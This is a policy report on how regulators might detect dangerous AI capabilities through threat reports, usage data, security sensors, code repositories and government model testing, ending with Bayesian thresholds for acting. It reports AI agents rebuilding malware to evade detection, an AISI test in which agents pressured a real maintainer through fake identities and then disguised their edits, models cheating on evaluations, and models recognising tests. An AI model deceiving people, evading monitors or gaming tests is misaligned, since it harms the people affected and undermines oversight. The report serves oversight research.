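Providers publish threat reports that describe some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance and biological misuse. For the hacking cases, it describes the attackers, their targets and the parts of the work that Claude did.

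These reports come too late to serve as warnings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic published this report on 10 September, so the public may have waited about nine months to hear of an operation that ended in December. Some officials may have heard sooner, because Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

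Anthropic also chooses the most notable cases, so the reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Totals are a better guide, and in a separate analysis Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But if the total doubled the next year, a regulator would not know whether there were more attackers or Anthropic had become better at catching them.

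### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known discovery from a provider's logs is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, but Anthropic eventually detected them because their activity was sustained.

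Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities it did not name. It told the public on 13 November (Fortune, 2025), about two months after it detected the campaign.

Any regulator that Anthropic contacted directly could have known weeks before the public, while the others had to wait for the announcement. In both cases the information came from Anthropic, so no regulator learned of it before the company reported it. Anthropic's account does not mention a victim who noticed first. The company also said it could see only the use of Claude, so if the group was also using other companies' models, only those companies could have known.

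### Cloud companies

Many AI companies rent computers from cloud companies, which know how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. These records show little about what a model can do. They might show that a customer had finished a large training run and started using the resulting model heavily, because training and running a model can load the chips differently. They are therefore one of the few outside sources that could reveal internal deployment. But a company that owns its data centres leaves no such records with anyone else, and some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, develop AI models themselves.

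Billing records can also point to the wrong person. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a victim, so an investigator who traced the billing records would have found the victim first.

Cloud companies have little reason to volunteer information about their largest customers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, reports an investigator's view that voluntary sharing of safety data is "deeply unlikely". Authorities would therefore need legal orders to get the information. The European Commission's power to request documents under the AI Act applies to model providers, not to cloud companies that only rent out computers. Police can seek an order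 for a cloud company's records, but only if they suspect a crime.

### Services that route requests

Some software developers send their requests to a routing service, such as OpenRouter, which forwards them to whichever company's model the developers choose. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, using anonymised records about the requests instead of their text.

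On a service like this, a new capability might show up as users switching quickly to a new model, or letting a model take more actions through software tools. The change could be visible within days of the model's release.

OpenRouter's usage data is easy to get. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used the company's public rankings to measure the use of individual models and applications. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) used a full 90-day export of OpenRouter's token logs. OpenRouter lists Reuters and the Brookings Institution among the users of its figures, and a regulator could use the same figures.

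Some applications do not let OpenRouter display their usage. Its data also leaves out customers who connect directly to a provider and models that a provider uses only internally. A jump in traffic may also reflect only a model's low price.

### Security firms and decoy computers

Security firms place sensors on their customers' networks to record connections and attempted break-ins. They also run decoys, which are computers with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to get in is probably an intruder. A new hacking ability would show up in these records as attacks that are faster, more thorough or more successful. The sensors record an attack while it happens, but analysts may take weeks to connect attacks on different customers. A regulator can buy the firms' reports, ask for their data or run its own decoys, all without an AI company's permission.

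In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought that attacks by current AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Such attacks may become harder to detect. Anthropic's September report describes how a group it links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it.

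Microsoft published an account of one of this group's methods in July 2026, six to ten weeks before Anthropic's report. So outsiders can publicly describe an attack before the provider does. Anthropic does not say whether Microsoft knew the attackers were using AI.

The main weakness of security teams' attack records is that they may not show whether AI was involved. A practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that teams don't record this because it makes no difference to stopping the attack. A regulator could ask them to start recording it. Decoy systems can also help detect AI, for instance by including hidden text that a person would never see but an AI agent might read and obey. But even a clear sign of AI would rarely identify which model was used.

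### Code repositories

Software developers publish much of their work on public sites, where anyone can see what they are building for AI agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent tool is a program that lets an AI model do something outside the conversation, such as search a database, send an email or transfer money. Stein, who works at Britain's AI Security Institute, needed no private logs from AI companies for the study.

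Stein used download counts as a rough measure of use. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The institute also tried this kind of monitoring with Britain's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make payments. To spot criminal use, Stein suggests watching whether tools such as password guessers become popular.

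Public tools can appear well before the large companies offer the same thing. A developer published an unofficial Google Calendar tool on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added one to its product four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI did so eight months later, in August. A regulator watching the public sites would have known that agents could manage people's calendars long before millions of customers had the feature.

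A download shows only that someone installed a tool, which they may never use or may use thousands of times. Download data was available for only a fifth of the packages in the study, and it leaves out tools that run on remote servers. A tool also shows what an agent can try to do, but not whether the model is good enough to succeed.

Download counts for open-weight models are public too. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of modified models on Hugging Face that were downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

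Public traces sometimes reveal an unreleased model. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left material about Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store. According to Bollinger and colleagues, outsiders learned of the model, its capabilities and the company's own risk assessment weeks before any official announcement. The leak gave early notice of a dangerous capability, but regulators can't rely on companies accidentally exposing their own documents.

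### Counts of newly reported flaws

Public lists of software flaws, such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, could show that AI models have become better at finding such flaws. The strongest sign would be a rise in serious flaws listed for software that experts had already examined closely. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic has said that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

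The total count of new flaws is a weak signal. Suppose a list usually grows by about 4,000 flaws a month, give or take a few hundred. If a model found another 200, nobody would notice the change in the total, but if all 200 were in web browsers, which usually have 100 a month, the browser count would triple. A regulator should therefore count flaws separately by type of software and severity, and note who found them.

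The signal is also slow, because finders commonly wait about 90 days before they publish a flaw. The rise could have other causes, such as larger rewards for finding flaws or a change in how the list's editors count them. Attackers don't report the flaws they intend to use, so the list may not include them.

An advantage of flaw counts over most usage data is that they can reflect the use of a secret internal model. If a company used such a model to find flaws and reported them to the software's makers, the public list would eventually show the increase, even if the company never mentioned the model.

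| Data | Possible sign of a new capability | How soon | How a regulator can get it | If the provider says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's request logs | Accounts complete attacks that earlier models could not | Recorded in seconds; recognised later | Request or legal order | Only by legal order |
| Cloud billing and traffic | A large training run ends and heavy use begins | Hours to a month | Mainly legal order | Works if the provider rents its computers |
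| Routing services | Users move to a new model or let it take more actions | Days after release | Free rankings; request for more detail | Works for released models |
| Security sensors and decoys | Faster or more thorough attacks | During the attack; weeks to connect cases | Purchase, request or its own decoys | Works, but rarely identifies the model |
| Code repositories | New agent tools become popular | Sometimes months before large companies offer them | Free | Works |
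| Lists of reported flaws | More serious flaws in well-examined software | Often about three months | Free | Works, but does not identify the model |

### Which traces would show an AI out of control?

In a study published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues asked how far open-source intelligence (investigation based on public information) could detect an AI system acting outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigations, then rated 12 observable traces by how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

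| Traces | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run large models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or a system copying itself | Low from open sources; high with regulatory access | High |
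| Purchasing and regulatory records; public code; incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security; habits in how agents set up websites and servers; unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The Loss of Control Observatory already collects conversations that users post. An AI agent with no reason to save effort might be excessively thorough and disguise a whole program, while a human intruder might alter one part of it and rename a few variables.

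The study's strongest case is for watching network traffic. An agent that depends on a leading model must send each step of its reasoning to the computers that run the model, and only a few companies operate such computers. Encryption hides the content, but a network operator can still see which machines connect to those companies, when and how often. A cybersecurity director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

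Others were less confident. Ordinary software developers now send so much traffic to these companies that only unusual timing or volume would stand out. A security engineer who had worked on automatically detecting odd behaviour said "we never really succeeded at that". The study presents the method as possible without special powers, but someone has to collect the traffic, and outsiders seldom have access to the networks that carry it.

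Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the most informative data, including model telemetry and internal logs, are private. They conclude that no one can use open sources alone to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They want laws that give oversight bodies access to private records, and a monitoring organisation that takes no money from the AI industry.

When the study came out, its authors knew of no confirmed case they could test their ratings on. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Watching traffic to the companies that run models would probably not have helped, because the agents' models were running inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's private logs recorded the unexpected connections. Public code repositories also held traces, but outsiders took months to find them. In this case, at least, the private records mattered most,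 as the study predicted.

### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell AI models about their health, work and relationships. A government that could read those conversations to look for hackers could also use them to look for dissidents. Summaries are safer, but not completely private. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

A regulator could limit itself to summaries and seek a court order when it needs to see a particular account. But the minimum group size that protects users' privacy also hides rare cases, which is why Anthropic drops that minimum when looking for abuse. A regulator that received only the privacy-protected version would know less than the company. It could ask the company to run a more detailed search and send the results, but it would have to trust the company to search properly. An independent auditor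 could watch the search without taking copies of any conversations.

Providers also worry that competitors could learn from usage data who their customers are and what they buy. Cloud records might reveal when a company's next model is due. Tamkin and colleagues note that competitive pressure can keep usage data secret even when publishing it would serve the public. These concerns justify restricting access to the data a regulator holds, but they are a weak reason to withhold it from the regulator, since the European Commission can already demand something as sensitive as a model's source code.

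### Too many false alarms

Dangerous uses are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider handles ten million conversations a day, and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would give nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If each alert took five minutes to check, the provider would need more than 100 people working full days.

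Looking at accounts instead of single conversations reduces false alarms. If those ten million conversations came from a million accounts with ten each, and the provider investigated only accounts with at least three flags in a day, chance alone would produce about one false alarm a week.

In practice there would be many more, because a filter tends to make the same mistake repeatedly about the same person. Anthropic found that its filters flagged harmless programming questions related to security, so a network engineer might be flagged every day. The three-flag threshold makes review manageable, but an attacker who knows about it could stay below it by spreading his work over many accounts.

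### Private hardware and internal models

A person who runs an open-weight model on his own computers sends no requests to a provider and has no account or bill with one. Bollinger and colleagues found that a model run this way leaves almost no traces outside those computers. Several of their experts were not very worried, because models that run on consumer computers reason poorly. One expert put the limit at computers costing less than $5,000.

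That reassurance does not apply to well-funded attackers. According to the study's figures, a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, which fit in one or two large servers. A government or a successful criminal group can buy those and run the best open-weight models in secret. Their attacks still have to reach somebody else's network, so security sensors and decoys would still work when most other usage data was missing.

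Internal models are harder to observe because almost no one except the provider has records of their use. If a company keeps a dangerous model properly contained on its own computers, an outsider can't learn from usage data what the model can do, and can see at most that the company is using a lot of electricity.

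## What can a regulator find by testing models itself?

A regulator that tests a model itself can find a dangerous capability before anyone uses it, and does not have to rely on the company's account of the results. The best-known public testers, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so their findings depend partly on which models they can get.

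A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has that ability, but if it fails, the testers know only that it failed under the conditions they chose.

### Why a failed test proves little

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers and no defenders. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the task as stealing data from a protected database through a chain of 32 steps, such as finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving between machines. The model starts with access to the network and standard hacking tools. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

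A regulator that had allowed each model 10 million tokens per attempt would have recorded only failures and missed the capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the models the institute tested could finish with a budget below 30 million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, raising the budget from 10 million to 30 million tokens would have added about $17 per attempt.

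AISI therefore recommends testing a model at several token budgets and plotting its success rate against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon at 80% success from about two hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a tester who never raises the limit will underestimate each new generation by more.

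An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At the Opus 4.6 price, a billion tokens would cost about $850, so one attempt at a week-long task could cost thousands of dollars. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

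AISI tests models with a simple scaffold and acknowledges that a stronger one would get better results from the same model. It also warns that software bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise do. Its staff read transcripts of the attempts to look for such problems, because they can't be identified from a pass rate.

Testers could easily misread a model's failure. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that imitates an industrial site. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Testers therefore learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

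### A later version and a little luck

Companies continue to train a model after testers first see it. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at another point in its training. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both tests allowed up to 100 million tokens.

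With so few attempts, luck could explain some of this. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still beat the older one by at least this much nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing, because no model had solved it before. A regulator that tested only the first version would have had an outdated result within weeks, even though the company had not announced a new model.

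Luck can also completely hide a capability that an attacker could find by trying more times. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. Even a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten about one time in 20.

A regulator also needs to check a model's successes, because the model may have cheated. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file passes without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

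### Models that notice the test

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment, AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. An agent that can work this out could also behave unusually well during a test or deliberately do badly.

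Testers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but that reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. In May 2026 AISI published a report on how well today's methods of overseeing AI would hold up as models improve, and how those methods could get worse. Testers can also make a test look more like ordinary use, or train the model further to draw out an ability it does not show when prompted. Further training usually requires the model's parameters, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

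### Three kinds of access

| Model | What the regulator needs | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Enough computing power | The model with or without its safeguards, for as long as it likes | Attackers can download the model too |
| Available through a public interface | A customer account | The product as customers receive it | The provider can block tests, change the model or close the account |
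| Unreleased | The provider's consent or a legal order | The newest model, perhaps without safeguards | The provider may refuse, or its own government may object |

Only open-weight models let a regulator run tests independently of the provider. The regulator can keep a copy of the model, test it again when better tools appear, and let other laboratories check the results. The provider does not know what the regulator is looking for.

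A regulator learns less from testing through a customer account. Safeguards may block the test, as happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models. The regulator then knows that the product refused, but an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Even so, the regulator can test many released models cheaply this way. At Opus 4.6's price, ten full attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $850, far less than building the simulated network or hiring people who can interpret the results.

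### Tests of Chinese models

American and British testers have used this kind of access to examine Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it trailed the leading American models and was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

Its successor, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The two institutes published a joint test on 23 July and updated it in August. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

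| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average progress out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: full solutions in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| ExploitBench: full control of the target in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench uses known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to do this or from attacking the simulated network.

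Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it access and told it to attack. Only 100 days before Kimi K3's release, Anthropic had announced the first model to complete The Last Ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately.

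The comparison is not perfectly even. To measure the most the American models could do, the testers switched off the models' safeguards, which outsiders normally cannot do without the companies' help. The testers could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is more uncertain than the others.

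### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. It matched each open model with earlier closed models that performed about as well and compared their release dates. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February, a four-month lag. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier.

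AISI measured a lag of six to ten months during most of 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed to four to seven months, although the new estimate is based on few models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but it did worse on The Last Ones than a model released seven months earlier. The new estimate therefore applies to the best open model, and others can be further behind.

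AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tools for them, so the true lag may be shorter. AISI also made the estimate before testing Kimi K3, and it does not know whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

A regulator can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate roughly how long others have to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, criminals may get an open model with the same skill and no safeguards between May and August. Hospitals and power companies have until then to repair their systems. But if the company with the closed model says nothing, the regulator may discover the skill only when an open model acquires it, and by then the time for repairs has run out. If the company used its model internally before January, those months add to the delay.

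AISI measured only hacking, so the lag for other dangers could be quite different.

### When a government's own test went wrong

With a provider's help, testers can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI had this access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests began to target real people, as described in its *Incident Report*.

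On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent working on a simulated attack had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share software. It had researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

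AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor estimate of how often the models would take such actions elsewhere, partly because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

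AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so the agents had not escaped. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, so AISI took three days to notice them. On 21 July, OpenAI had announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. AISI admits it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify such access each time and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Any regulator that starts testing dangerous models would need the same protections from the first day.

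Despite its faults, the test gave AISI, a public body, direct evidence of a dangerous tendency. AISI found the behaviour in its own records and did not have to wait for Anthropic to report it. But AISI needed the companies' cooperation to test the models in this form, so the test was not an independent source of evidence.

AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating this behaviour as important evidence, though a tester who believed the model's written reasoning might dismiss it as play-acting. They found similar results in other companies'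 models, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

### Who knew about Claude Mythos Preview?

Governments had very uneven access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The press reported on the model first, because of the leak from Anthropic's unsecured data store. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a draft announcement in which the company described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was testing a new model with early customers. Any regulator that read the article knew the company, the model's name and the nature of the danger 12 days before Anthropic announced the model.

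American officials may have known even earlier. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on 7 April that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A spokesperson said in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* that the company had briefed senior officials "prior to any external release".

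Whether those briefings came before the leak depends on what the spokesperson meant by "external release". Early customers already had the model on 26 March, so if their access counted, officials knew before the press did. If the spokesperson meant the launch on 7 April, the first briefing could have come after the leak. The contacts with known dates do not settle the question. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security with company leaders about a week before the launch, and Anthropic confirmed a meeting with top officials at around the same time.

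Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and published detailed results on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings in Britain and America. AISI has not said when it received the model, but it probably had access before the announcement on 7 April, because it calls the work "pre-deployment testing" and published its results six days later.

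### Why the EU had not tested it

The EU had no comparable access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and the BSI had not been able to test it. The European Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but did not answer when asked whether it had access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* later reported that the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

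One reason was legal. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Her argument has limits, since the Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. But the Commission's power to order an evaluation did not begin until August, so in April it could only request one.

The Decoder puts more weight on technical capacity. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £100 million in public funding and permission to pay above normal civil service rates. It had already tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had trouble hiring, and good candidates took other jobs while waiting for its decisions. A company has more reason to share an unreleased model with people who can find something useful in it. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI gave the EU access to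 its models.

| Date in 2026 | Access to Anthropic's Mythos models |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Fortune reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its test results |
| 28 May | European Commission officials are due in San Francisco to ask for access |
| 1 June | Bloomberg reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, will get access |
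| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

Bloomberg reported the planned visit to San Francisco in *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) and the agreement in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The confirmation came more than three months later, and Newman (2026) covered it for MLex in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

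OpenAI gave ENISA access much sooner than Anthropic did. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA could test GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

### Access that a third party can stop

AISI's position weakened on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although American bodies had access (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model. Anthropic did not explain the decision.

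Three weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so either the policy was new or American testers had finished with that model before AISI tested it.

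Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) had described the company's work with both institutes as voluntary. After the Mythos 5.1 decision, Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI, argued that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A law would help against a reluctant company, but might not if the company's own government forbade the test. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and cut off foreign users, which may also explain part of ENISA's wait.

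AISI can still test such models once they are publicly available, but it would lose the weeks of testing before release and might have to work with the safeguards switched on.

### How far an estimate trails the truth

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to calculate how much weak testing impairs detection. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. The true level rises as AI improves, and the testers' estimate is the highest level any of their tests detects. In this model, a test can miss a danger but never gives a false alarm, so the estimate is never above the true level.

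Let y be the true level and k the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per level of the scale. If k is the same at every level, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is:

F(x) = e^(−k(y − x))

The probability of a large gap between x and y falls quickly when k is high. Once y is well above zero, the estimate is on average about 1/k levels below the true level.

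In their example, danger rises by one level per period and the government wants to know when it passes level 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. Values of k = 2 and k = 0.5 reproduce the published results:

| | Strong tests (k = 2) | Weak tests (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between estimate and truth | About 0.5 levels | About 2 levels |
| Average delay in noticing that danger has passed level 5 | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
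| Chance of never noticing | Almost zero | About 8% |
| Chance of never noticing if k falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 9% | About 41% |

The average delay counts only the cases in which the testers notice before danger reaches level 10. In the last row, nobody has built good tests for the most dangerous models. The weak tests miss the crossing about two times in five, because they can catch it only in the short stretch between levels 5 and 6. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests just beyond today's models and much harder ones. A government that starts late has to spend more money in less time, with less evidence about what to spend it on.

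These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of any real institute. Nobody knows k for AISI's tests, and dangerous capabilities may grow at different speeds. Assuming no false alarms is also too optimistic, given how often AISI has caught models cheating.

The example assumes that testers get each model as soon as it exists. Any wait for access lengthens the delay by the same amount. If each period lasts six months, the strong tests detect the crossing after three months on average and the weak ones after nine. A regulator that used the strong tests but received every model five months late, roughly ENISA's wait for a Mythos model, would detect it after eight months on average. That is one month sooner than a regulator with immediate access and tests a quarter as sensitive.

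## How should weak signals be combined, and when is there enough to act?

A regulator trying to tell whether a model is dangerous will often have only weak signals, such as a surprising benchmark score, an incident that nobody has fully explained and a warning from a researcher. Each could have an innocent cause, and the regulator will rarely get one piece of evidence that settles the question. It therefore needs a way to judge the signals together and a rule for how sure it must be before it acts.

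### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal supports a conclusion. It is the chance of seeing the signal if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the conclusion is false. Suppose 30% of models with an undisclosed dangerous capability would show a sudden benchmark jump, compared with 10% of models without one. The ratio is then 3. A signal with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change the regulator's estimate.

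To combine signals, the regulator converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies by each ratio in turn. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Evidence so far | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Add a benchmark jump | 3 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Add an incident | 5 | 15 to 49 | 23% |
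| Add a researcher's alert, if independent | 4 | 60 to 49 | 55% |
| Add the same alert, if it merely repeats the incident | 1.2 | 18 to 49 | 27% |

Odds of 60 to 49 mean 60 chances out of 109, or 55%.

The last two rows differ because multiplying the ratios is correct only if each signal adds new evidence. If the researcher tested the model herself, her alert is separate evidence. If she wrote to the regulator after reading about the incident, her alert adds little, because she would probably have written whether or not the model was dangerous. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, a dozen experts could have warned about AI agents even if none of them had seen anything new. A regulator should therefore check where each signal came from before multiplying the ratios.

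The absence of a signal is also evidence, but often weak evidence. If 10% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones would cause a reported incident, the likelihood ratio for no reported incident is 90/98, or 0.92. That lowers the starting 2% probability that the model is dangerous to only about 1.8%.

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI, and there are too few confirmed cases to do it well. If all three ratios in the example were half as large, the final probability would be 13%, and if all were twice as large, it would be 91%. If the starting probability were 0.5% instead of 2%, the original ratios would give 23%. A regulator should therefore treat the result as a rough estimate in which even the first digit may be wrong. The calculation is still useful if every probability in that range would lead to the same decision.

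### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the capability exists, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and B the harm averted by acting on a real one, after subtracting the cost of the action. Acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (B + C)

If a needless inquiry does one unit of harm and a justified one prevents 20, the regulator should open an inquiry when the probability that it is justified exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In the example, the benchmark jump alone is enough to pass that threshold. The final results of 13% and 91% both pass it too, so the regulator can open an inquiry before settling the argument about the ratios.

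An information request takes some of a company's staff time. A halt to deployment cuts off every customer, including hospitals and security teams that may rely on the model, so a mistaken halt costs far more. With more invented costs, the thresholds might be:

| Step | Cost if false alarm | Harm averted if real | Act above | Evidence that would be enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request information | 0.1 | 8 | 1% | None beyond the starting 2% |
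| Open an inquiry | 1 | 20 | 5% | Benchmark jump |
| Order an evaluation of the model | 4 | 30 | 12% | Jump and incident |
| Halt deployment | 40 | 60 | 40% | All three, if the alert is independent |

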